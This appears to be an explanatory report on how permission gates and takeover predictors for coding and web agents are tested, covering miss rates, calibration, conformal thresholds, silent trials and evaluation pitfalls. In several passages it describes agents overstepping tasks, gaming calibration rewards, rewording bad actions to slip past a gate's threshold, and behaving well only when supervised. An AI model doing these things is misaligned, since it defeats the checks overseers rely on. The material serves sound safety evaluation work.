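Cursor's Auto-review is a small model that can open files before it allows or blocks an agent's action. This helps with a command such as "python script.py", whose effect depends on the script. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor tested the model on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its developers' sessions. The company added invented examples of rare dangers, such as an agent reading passwords or changing live customer data. It also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the model allowed an action in some runs and blocked it in others,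 for example six to four, the policy was usually too vague.

Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Like auto mode, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent often finds a narrower or safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions Auto-review misses or how many of its blocks are mistaken. The low block rate makes it less likely to annoy users, but a reviewer that was too lenient would also have a low block rate.

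OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a gate with the same name. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks its network access, and the gate reviews only requests to act outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gate's effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The gate reviewed those 720 and blocked 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the blocks and asked the user after the other three.

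Trębacz and colleagues also tested the gate on a sample of requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to measuring agreement with the overseer, but a gate that approved everything would score 100% because the sample left out requests that users had refused. Those requests would be a better test. The gate blocked 90.3% of invented examples of overreach.

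### Risky actions and unwanted ones

None of these gates is designed to stop the problems that developers most often step in to correct. When an agent misunderstands a task or overcomplicates a solution, the result is usually edits to the project's own files, which auto mode allows without review and Codex's sandbox normally permits. Participants in Salerno and colleagues' study also had agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions.

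The gates also don't adapt to how a particular user supervises. Auto mode's customers can add rules about what to trust or block, but given the same rules and messages, the classifier gets the same input whether the user interrupts constantly or never. A takeover predictor could distinguish between these users. It would be a poor replacement for the existing gates, though, because it would learn not to predict a takeover for dangers the user tends to overlook.

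### Company figures and outside tests

Most of the figures on these gates come from Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI, which benefit if customers believe that their agents can safely work for longer without a person. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. But Anthropic doesn't give auto mode's false-alarm rate for those sessions, and the testers may be easy to outperform.

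Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional then, so the two groups may also have differed in their users and tasks.

Another comparison, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, tested attacks hidden in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no gate, so the models themselves account for nearly all of Claude's good result, and the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds.

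The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on hidden attacks (Willison, 2026). Anthropic itself reported the 17% miss rate when it introduced auto mode, and said the system was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

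Auto mode has done worse in independent tests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or acceptable risks weren't. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. But among the 160 actions it did check, it still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the paper was published in April 2026.

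*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so its results reflect the design more than the product. Of 682 tasks with a built-in danger, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no gate. The run without a gate used different agent software, which may explain part of the difference.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also built their own gate, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated container, judges what the command did, and undoes the changes if it blocks the command. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier and everything else stayed the same, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Of 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper.

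These researchers also have a system to promote, but there is good reason to expect their result. The command "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, and the command doesn't show which. A takeover predictor given only the command would have the same difficulty, and so would the user, who can't object to a deletion she can't foresee.

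## Calibration: whether a predicted takeover probability means what it says

The gates that Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI have released either allow an action or block it. A takeover predictor gives a probability, and comparing it with a threshold makes sense only if the probability is accurate. If the gate should ask at 15%, but users take over in only 8% of the cases forecast at 20%, the gate will ask many unnecessary questions.

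### Measuring calibration

To check a predictor's calibration, a developer can group past actions by predicted probability and count the takeovers in each group. The table shows an invented example of 1,000 actions with 147 takeovers, which matches the 14.7% base rate in Guo and colleagues' test data.

| Predicted probability | Actions | Takeovers | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 3 points |
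| 20% | 250 | 20 | 8% | 12 points |
| 50% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each group:

0.6 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.068

With a 15% threshold, this gate would trigger questions at 400 of the 1,000 actions. If the forecasts matched the observed takeover rates, it would trigger only 150 questions. The other 250 would prevent just 20 takeovers.

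The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 20% adds 0.04 if the user doesn't step in and 0.64 if she does. The score here is 0.0638, and lower is better. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a standard way to split it into three parts:

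Brier score = reliability − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps, so it measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how far the observed shares in the groups are from the base rate, so it is higher when the predictor separates risky actions from safe ones. In the example, the decomposition is 0.0081 − 0.0697 + 0.1254.

ECE can change with the number of groups and where their boundaries fall. Small samples also produce gaps between predicted and observed takeover rates by chance. Splitting Guo and colleagues' 251 test steps into ten groups would put about 25 in each, and in a group that size the observed rate would typically differ from a perfectly calibrated forecast of 20% by about 6 points. If takeovers are rare and the ten groups have equal width, nearly every forecast falls in the group from 0 to 10%. Forecasts that are too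 high for scrolling can then cancel out forecasts that are too low for purchases.

### A calibrated forecast can be useless

Suppose a model predicts 14.7% at every step of the same data. Its ECE is zero, but a gate using it would never ask at a 15% threshold and would always ask at a 14% threshold. The Brier score penalizes this constant forecast because its resolution is zero. It scores 0.125, about twice as bad as the miscalibrated predictor in the table.

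Whether a Brier score is good depends on how often the event happens. A constant forecast of the base rate scores below 0.20 for any event that happens less than about 27% of the time, and at a base rate of 2% it scores 0.02. A score below 0.20 may therefore be no better than the constant forecast, although *Safety-oriented and explainable machine learning for KSI crash risk prediction*, a study of fatal and serious road crashes, treats such a score as generally good for rare events. A takeover predictor's score should always be reported with the constant forecast's score.

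Real predictors can come close to the constant forecast. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested takeover prediction on 162 hours of ordinary driving by 150 people. Its measure was average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals the base rate for random guessing. A model that received the driver's pedal and steering signals scored 0.478, against a base rate of 0.120. When the researchers removed those signals and used only data from at least a second before the driver acted, the score fell to 0.056, against a base rate of 0.035. Longer recordings and larger models barely helped. A calibrated version of such a model would output close to 3.5% nearly all the time.

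This is much worse than the results from Munich, where a model predicted most disengagements seven seconds ahead. Ordinary drivers may take over more often for reasons the sensors don't record, such as wanting to take a different road.

### What takeover studies report

None of the main takeover studies appears to report calibration. Pakdamanian and colleagues give accuracy, F1 and tables of right and wrong predictions. Guo and colleagues score their models' decisions to ask or continue, not probabilities. BATON also reports false alarms per hour and warning time. The closest precedent is probably *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022), which covers the confidence of driver observation models, not takeovers.

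This omission matters because of how researchers prepare their data. Half of Kuhn's sequences from Munich ended in a disengagement. Suppose a model trained on such data is calibrated on it and outputs 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one stretch of driving in 360 ends in a takeover, the odds shrink by a factor of 359, and the true probability is about 2.4%. The ranking of the stretches doesn't change, so the AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem. BATON's models also learned from a reduced set of uneventful driving, and some gave takeovers extra weight, so their raw outputs need a similar correction.

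The driving model in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system already in use on the road, estimates the probability of its own disengagement over five time spans. On five test routes, Wang and colleagues found that its average precision was 0.293, compared with 0.771 for their own model, which received the driver's inputs. They compared only how well the models ranked the risk of takeover. The same data could be used to check whether openpilot's 20% forecasts come true 20% of the time, although five routes with 30 takeovers are too few for a firm answer.

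### Agents' estimates of their own success

Researchers have studied agents' forecasts of their own success more closely than takeover probabilities. A gate could use these forecasts as an input, and Chow's rule depends on this kind of number.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models 499 real software problems and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after each tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would solve. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

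In another experiment, models could accept or decline coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of the chance of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. An overconfident agent that asks for help whenever its confidence is low would likewise ask too rarely.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder software tasks. After an agent had finished, another agent built on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct:

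| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made during the task were no more useful. Claude's average was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Between the last two points it must have passed the true rate of 27%, and the average would have looked right there. But the estimates fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones, and the AUROC was 0.52 at both the halfway and three-quarter points.

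Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. A simple statistical correction reduced it to 0.01, but it couldn't improve the ranking, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The corrected estimates were probably nearly all close to 35%, which would make them almost as uniform as the constant forecast of 14.7%.

Long tasks also make it harder to combine estimates. Lin and colleagues show that even when the probabilities are calibrated at every step, multiplying them can give the wrong probability for the whole run, because errors at different steps are correlated. The same applies to takeovers. If each of ten actions has a 5% chance of a takeover, the chance of at least one is about 40% if they are independent. It is 5% if the same 5% of sessions have a takeover at every action, and 50% if no session has more than one.

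*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also tests four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the runs. Two other proposals evaluate the whole run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores the run's last, average or lowest confidence, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate model on how confidence changes during the run.

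Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for stating a confidence *c* close to the eventual outcome *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

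which is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. On simulated household tasks, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. Such an agent could warn the user at the start that a task may be too hard, but it would be less able to pick the moment when she should step in.

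The formula's term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when failure is certain, so an agent could also raise this reward by making sure it fails. Hathidara also rewarded success, which discourages this. A developer who trains an agent to forecast takeovers would need a similar safeguard, or the agent could gain reward by provoking takeovers.

### Why takeover probabilities drift

A calibrated predictor may not stay calibrated, because how often takeovers happen depends on the user and the agent. Users differ in style, as the four groups in CowCorpus illustrate. Suppose half of all actions come from users who stop 2% of them and half from users who stop 20%. A forecast of 11% for everyone is calibrated overall, but it is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

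A user's behavior also changes over time. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more of the agent's turns than beginners do, while Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Developers also keep improving the agent, which should make takeovers rarer. Because some of these changes make takeovers more likely and others make them less likely, a developer can't assume that an old predictor errs on the safe side.

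If only the overall rate of takeovers changes, multiplying the odds in every forecast by the same factor is enough to correct them. For example, if an improved agent halves the odds of a takeover at every action, an old forecast of 20% becomes 11%. But if the new agent no longer mishandles drop-down menus and now makes subtler mistakes, the predictor also ranks actions by risk incorrectly and needs new training data.

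Testing a predictor on new users is separate from testing it on new versions of the agent. In BATON, a model that predicted when drivers would switch the automation on had an average precision of 0.454 on later trips by drivers it had learned from, and 0.236 on new drivers. For detecting takeovers, average precision was 0.532 on later trips and 0.479 on new drivers, a smaller difference. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends testing a driver model separately on new drivers and on new ways of interacting with them. For a web agent, the second test might mean changing how the agent words its questions.

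### Calibration by user and by stakes

An average score can also hide errors on the actions that matter most. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are irreversible payments. The predictor assigns each a 5% chance of takeover, but the user would stop half of them. These errors add only 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045 to the ECE and about 0.002 to the Brier score. But a gate with a 15% threshold would let all ten payments through, including the five the user would have stopped.

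BATON gives an example of a misleading average, though for ranking rather than calibration. The model's pooled average precision was about 0.4, but it was 0.72 when the driver took back only the steering and 0.05 when the driver took back steering and speed together.

Developers should check calibration separately for payments, deletions and messages, and for different kinds of users. Small samples make this difficult. In CowCorpus, the group that tended to finish tasks themselves had 11 interventions in 131 steps, and the hands-on group had 37 in 296. The first group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%, so it isn't clear that the two groups intervene at different rates. Calibrating a predictor for one new user is harder still. A sensible compromise is to start from the average for all users and move towards that user's own rate as their record grows.

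### Recalibration and calibrated losses

The simplest remedy is recalibration, which uses recent sessions to correct the predictor's outputs without changing the predictor. Saketos and colleagues name the classical methods. Histogram binning replaces each group's forecast with its observed takeover rate, so 20% in the table would become 8%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. Platt scaling is probably the best choice when takeovers are scarce, because it has only two parameters to estimate. At a base rate of 2%, the latest 1,000 actions contain only about 20 takeovers, and going further back brings in sessions with an older agent.

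Learning to defer has a calibration problem of its own. Mozannar and Sontag's loss leads to the right decisions in theory, but its outputs are hard to read as probabilities. If the expert is right with probability *p*, the ideal output for "defer" is *p*/(1 + *p*). This is the 0.47 in the earlier example, where the expert was right 90% of the time. To recover *p*, a developer calculates

*p* = *q*(defer) / (1 − *q*(defer))

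The network can output a *q*(defer) above 0.5, which makes the estimated probability greater than 1. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on half of the image classes and 20% of the time on the rest. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those values at 1, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.58%.

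Their alternative makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label and for whether the expert is right, so the estimate always lies between 0 and 1. The ECE fell to 3.01%, and accuracy was as good or better. They warn that this approach may do worse when data are scarce or very unbalanced, as takeover records are. Mao, Mohri and Zhong mention a later, 2023 alternative by Cao and colleagues, which keeps a single set of outputs but changes the softmax formula so that it also gives valid probabilities.

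These losses are used to estimate whether the expert would be right, not whether she would take over. They matter for a gate that compares the user's accuracy with the agent's. An ordinary yes-or-no takeover predictor doesn't need them because its output never exceeds 100%.

### Conformal thresholds

A developer may care more about missing few takeovers than about exact probabilities. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on misses, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

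The developer collects *n* takeovers from sessions without a gate and sorts the predictor's scores for them from lowest to highest. If the tolerated miss rate is *a*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = *a*(*n* + 1), rounded down

The gate asks whenever an action's score is at or above the threshold. The guarantee assumes that the next takeover is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means that every order of the *n* + 1 takeovers is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. The gate misses the takeover only if the new score is below the *k*-th lowest recorded score, which requires a rank of *k* or lower. Therefore

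P(miss) ≤ *k*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *a*

If *k* is zero, no recorded score can serve as the threshold, and the gate has to ask every time. A 1% miss rate therefore requires at least 99 recorded takeovers, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the lowest score among them. If humans take over on 2% of actions, collecting 99 takeovers takes about 5,000 actions. With the 11 interventions in the smallest CowCorpus group, the lowest miss rate the gate could support is 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

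The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of recorded takeovers, but a developer has only one. With 99 takeovers, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that none of them comes from the lowest-scoring 1% of all takeovers. If none does, the threshold is too high and the real miss rate is above 1%.

The method also puts no limit on false alarms. With the constant forecast of 14.7%, the threshold would be 14.7% and the system would ask the user at every step, which meets the guarantee but makes the gate useless. The guarantee doesn't apply separately to severe cases either. The 1% of takeovers that the gate misses could all involve payments, and a separate guarantee for payments would require 99 recorded takeovers involving payments.

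Exchangeability is a strong assumption for agents, and Lin and colleagues note that it fails when each step depends on what came before. Even improving the agent can break it. Suppose the gate catches 99 of every 100 takeovers, and developers then fix 90 of the mistakes behind the ones it caught. Ten takeovers remain and the gate still misses one, so its miss rate has risen from 1% to 10%, even though the user is better off.

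An agent that adapts to the gate can get bad actions past it. If the threshold is 4% and the agent keeps rewording a bad action until its score drops to 3%, the gate will miss every takeover that such actions would have prompted. The recorded takeovers came from an agent that had no reason to reword anything, so the 1% limit doesn't apply to an agent that does. Recalibrating on recent sessions could restore the limit, but only if an overseer still watches the actions the gate lets through.

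## Validation: how to test a gate that changes the behaviour it predicts

Testing a takeover predictor requires a record of whether the user took over, but a gate in use prevents part of that record from being collected. When the travel agent stops to ask about the seven-hour wait in Dallas, the user answers, and nobody finds out whether she would have stepped in unasked. Even a "no" doesn't show that she would have, because people who are asked object to things they would otherwise have let pass. When the gate lets an action through and she does nothing, she may have approved of it or she may not have been watching.

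Researchers call this a selective-labels problem: an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will miss his trial or commit another crime. If a judge detains him, he can do neither, so the records show these outcomes only for people who were free before trial. Medicine has long had a similar problem called verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive examination.

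In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 20 takeovers, the predictor caught 16, missed 4 and raised 49 false alarms. Those counts can only be measured in sessions without a gate. Once the gate acts, the log contains 65 questions and at most 4 takeovers, and it doesn't show which 16 questions prevented a takeover. If the user relaxes because the gate is on and stops only one of the four actions the predictor missed, the log contains one takeover instead of four, which makes the gate look better.

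Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had noticed the problem later. Auto mode's 17% miss rate therefore doesn't cover overreach that nobody noticed.

### Retraining on the gate's own decisions

A developer who retrains the predictor on this log has to decide how to label the 65 questions:

| Label for the questions | Takeovers in the training data | Apparent base rate |
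|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 69 of 1,000 | 6.9% |
| No takeover | 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Left out | 4 of 935 | 0.4% |

The true rate is 2%. The first choice labels all 49 false alarms as takeovers, so the gate will keep flagging such actions. The second trains the predictor to treat the 16 actions it was right to flag as safe. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes both feedback loops in medicine. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may prioritise someone else, the patient may then die, and retraining reinforces the error. If a warning leads to care that keeps a patient out of hospital, retraining on the good result makes the model underestimate the risk for the next patient.

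Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that leaving the questions out can produce a model as far from the right one as the permitted settings allow. In their example, a model has one adjustable weight, between 0 and some maximum. In terms of lending, raising the weight raises the predicted chance of repayment for 10% of applicants and lowers it for the other 90%, although all of them would repay. With complete records, the best weight is 0. But any weight above 0 makes the lender reject the larger group. The records then contain only the smaller group, and retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The applicants don't change their behaviour in this example, so the missing outcomes alone cause the error.

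They set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each missing outcome and train for the worst case within those limits. The result stays within a bounded distance of what complete records would give, and the bound tightens as the limits get closer together. A developer who knows nothing about the actions the gate asked about can only set limits of 0 and 100%, so evidence for narrower limits has to come from another source.

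Ordinary statistical corrections are unlikely to show whether users would have taken over if the gate had not asked. These corrections give extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed, even if the records include everything that influenced those decisions. For example, if a gate asks whenever the predicted chance of takeover is above 20%, its log has no unasked actions above 20% to reweight. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that unrecorded influences make direct adjustment impossible. For a web agent, one such influence is whether the user was looking at the screen.

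### Running the gate silently

The simplest way to get complete records is to run the gate without letting it act. It scores every action and logs what it would have done, while the user supervises the agent as before. *AI as an intervention* recommends the same method for medical software and calls it a "silent trial". A silent trial of the travel agent's gate lets a developer count misses and false alarms and check calibration.

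Silent running can also expose faults before they annoy anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an observer that monitors an agent in daily use for signs of made-up content. On its first day it raised a false alarm, which would have recurred daily, about a star-rating field that was legitimately repeated across roughly ten sources. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the observer then ran silently for 26 days without an alarm. This is good evidence about false alarms, but it would be evidence about misses only if something had gone wrong during that time.

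*Owner-Harm* (2026) reports a larger trial in which a gate called Nous ran silently beside a rule-based system for 30,204 calls and agreed with it 99.47% of the time. Two systems that let nearly everything through will nearly always agree, so the 161 disagreements are more informative. In 157 of them, Nous flagged a call that the rules had passed, and a review of a sample of these found that Nous was right. However, the reviewer was Nous's developer and knew its verdicts, which the paper acknowledges may have biased the review.

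Running a gate silently can't show how users would answer its questions or whether they would stop watching the agent. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes a similar point about diagnostic software, which can't be shown to save pathologists time if they don't see its results. Running the gate silently also doesn't reveal errors that the user overlooks.

A developer can use the same recordings to compare several gates. *READY or Not* (2026) has an agent complete test cases alone, saves the runs, and then tests many rules for sending finished work to a human. This works because each rule applies only after the agent has finished. But a gate that stops the travel agent at step 4 changes everything from step 5 onwards, so a recording can't show how the rest of that session would have gone.

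### Asking at random

A gate has an advantage over a judge because its developer can randomize some of its decisions. Suppose the gate would normally ask about 500 low-stakes actions, such as limiting a search to morning flights. It lets a random 50 of them proceed without asking, and users take over in 12. The best estimate is that users would have taken over in 24% of all 500 if the gate had not asked, although with only 50 cases the true share could be from about 13% to 38%. If the predictor's average forecast for these actions was 45%, it was too high.

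The system can also ask users about a few randomly chosen actions that the gate would normally let through. Their answers may reveal objections from users who weren't paying attention, but they don't show how often those users would have taken over.

Randomisation can also measure the effect of asking. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents a test of whether a model's predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict, and explains how to repeat it for monitoring. For a gate, it is better to randomise whole sessions than single actions, because a question at step 3 may make the user watch more closely at step 4.

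No responsible developer would randomly silence the gate before a non-refundable $1,900 booking, so random silence provides no evidence about the most important actions. It also measures takeovers by users who rely on a gate, while silent running measures takeovers by users who have never had one. Users who rely on a gate probably watch less closely. If takeovers of similar actions are much rarer under random silence, the gate has probably made users less attentive.

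### Later review and planted errors

To find errors that users don't notice, a developer needs reviewers with more time and information than users have. The reviewers can judge a random sample of actions, including ones that the gate let through, in light of the user's instructions and the final result. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar method for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. Experts estimate what would have happened, and because their estimates are imperfect, the researchers evaluate these cases separately from those with a known outcome.

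Reviewers shouldn't know what the gate decided, and some actions should go to two reviewers to check that they agree. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for controlling agents' payments, agreement among the judges was as low as a kappa of 0.167 at one level of the test. Review is also slow when errors are rare. Reviewers can find more errors by sampling risky actions more often, but the developer then has to correct the totals for the uneven sampling.

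A reviewer can see that the agent entered the wrong date, but not that this user would rather have flown to Fort Lauderdale. The user is the best judge of her preferences, so the developer could show her a few past actions the next day and ask about them. Her answers may depend on how the trip is turning out.

Planted errors are easier to count because the developer knows where they are. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the research company changed only the text of a permission prompt, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. To test the travel agent, a developer could use a trial account, change 15 May to 14 May in a proposed booking, and record whether the gate requests confirmation and whether the user notices the error. These are separate results, because a takeover predictor that lets through an error the user would overlook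 has predicted correctly.

Planted errors don't show how often the agent makes real errors, and they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Users who find some planted errors may also start looking for more.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

When a user takes over, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, a self-driving car company, estimates this. The simulation starts from the car's position and speed just before the safety driver took over, and the software continues to drive, using the recorded sensor data. If the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded path of another road user, there might have been a collision.

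But the other road user might have reacted. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the vehicle behind never has to brake. In the simulation without the takeover, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind drives into it, because that vehicle is following its recorded path. Waymo therefore runs a second simulation, in which a model of human reactions controls the other driver's braking and steering.

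The data cover more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. They include 18 actual contacts with other road users and 29 simulated ones, none likely to cause severe injuries. More than 99.9% of disengagements resulted in no contact when simulated.

In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give a very different figure. They write that in Google/Waymo simulations, about one in five reported manual disengagements would have led to a collision. They cite no source, and Waymo's paper doesn't support this as a figure for takeovers in general.

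The two figures probably refer to different sets of events. Schwall and colleagues count every disengagement, whatever the reason, and note that some California rules count only certain safety-relevant cases. Their results imply more than 27,000 disengagements, or over 4,400 per million miles. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the lowest rate any company reported in California in 2019 was 76 per million miles. One in five could be right for a small group of takeovers that companies had already selected as relevant to safety, but Waymo's figure for all takeovers is less than one in a thousand.

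A developer could replay user takeovers of a web agent by saving the browser's state at each one and letting the agent continue in a copy where purchases aren't real. The agent might book the flight with the long stop, or it might notice the problem by itself. It may behave differently each time, so each takeover needs several replays. Waymo had to simulate only a few seconds, whereas an agent's mistake may take 20 steps to do any damage, and the user might have reacted at any of them.

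The replay should also use the version of the agent that was running at the time. Waymo did this because its newer software already incorporated lessons from the same disengagements, so testing it on them could have been misleading. Even a perfect replay shows only how much harm the takeovers prevented, and provides no evidence about errors where nobody took over.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a gate catches every one of *n* dangerous actions in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect result is still compatible with a miss rate that high:

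| Dangerous cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Actions needed if 2% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150,000 |

These limits have 95% confidence, which means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system's failure rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how reliable the system seemed before the test.

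A single miss in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Auto mode's 17% corresponds to about nine misses in 52, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 8% and 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a gate that misses 20% of dangerous actions and one that misses 10%, a developer needs to test each gate on about 200 dangerous actions.

The calculations assume independent cases, but cases from the same user or session tend to be similar. *APort Vault* reports that 47.9% of the results at three levels of its test came from one session, and warns that treating them as independent would have made the results look far too certain. Suppose 300 takeovers come from 30 users, ten from each, and the correlation between the gate's results for the same user is 0.2. The 300 cases then count as only 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, independent cases. The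 upper limit after a perfect result is about 2.8% instead of 1%.

### Why fewer takeovers can mean less safety

Counting takeovers to see whether they become rarer would be much easier, and companies testing self-driving cars have published such counts for years, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate is not a measure of safety. Drivers often take over for reasons other than danger, and some dangerous situations lead to no disengagement because nobody notices them and no harm results. As the car improves, its driver may also pay less attention and be slower to suspect a problem.

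The same could happen with the travel agent. In the earlier example, the user stopped 12 of its 30 errors and 18 went through. Suppose a new version makes 25 errors, but the user now trusts it more and stops only 5. Takeovers due to errors have fallen from 12 to 5, while the errors that go through have risen from 18 to 20.

The counts also depend on where and how people use the system. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that motorway driving leads to fewer disengagements than driving on crowded city streets, that some drivers step in more readily than others, and that some companies leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary. An agent's takeover rate would also fall if its users gave it easier tasks.

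It is also risky to assume that a falling takeover rate will keep falling. Even if most updates improve a system, the latest one may have made it worse, and a forecast based on past takeovers won't reflect this until failures occur. Zhao, Salako and colleagues add that judging companies by their disengagement rates encourages them to improve the rate instead of safety.

California dropped its disengagement reports in 2026. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports didn't provide meaningful insights into safety and included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. This is closer to a measure of safety, though the department adopted it after lobbying from interested parties who wanted fewer routine events reported. Someone must also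 decide which takeovers were caused by a malfunction.

### Testing for gaming

An agent may behave well only when it expects someone to check. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple test for this. An agent has to reach a goal and loses a point for every step. It can take a shortcut across a tile where it loses 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is there in a random half of the runs, and the agent can tell which. The researchers want it to take the long way every time, so they also keep a hidden score that deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there.

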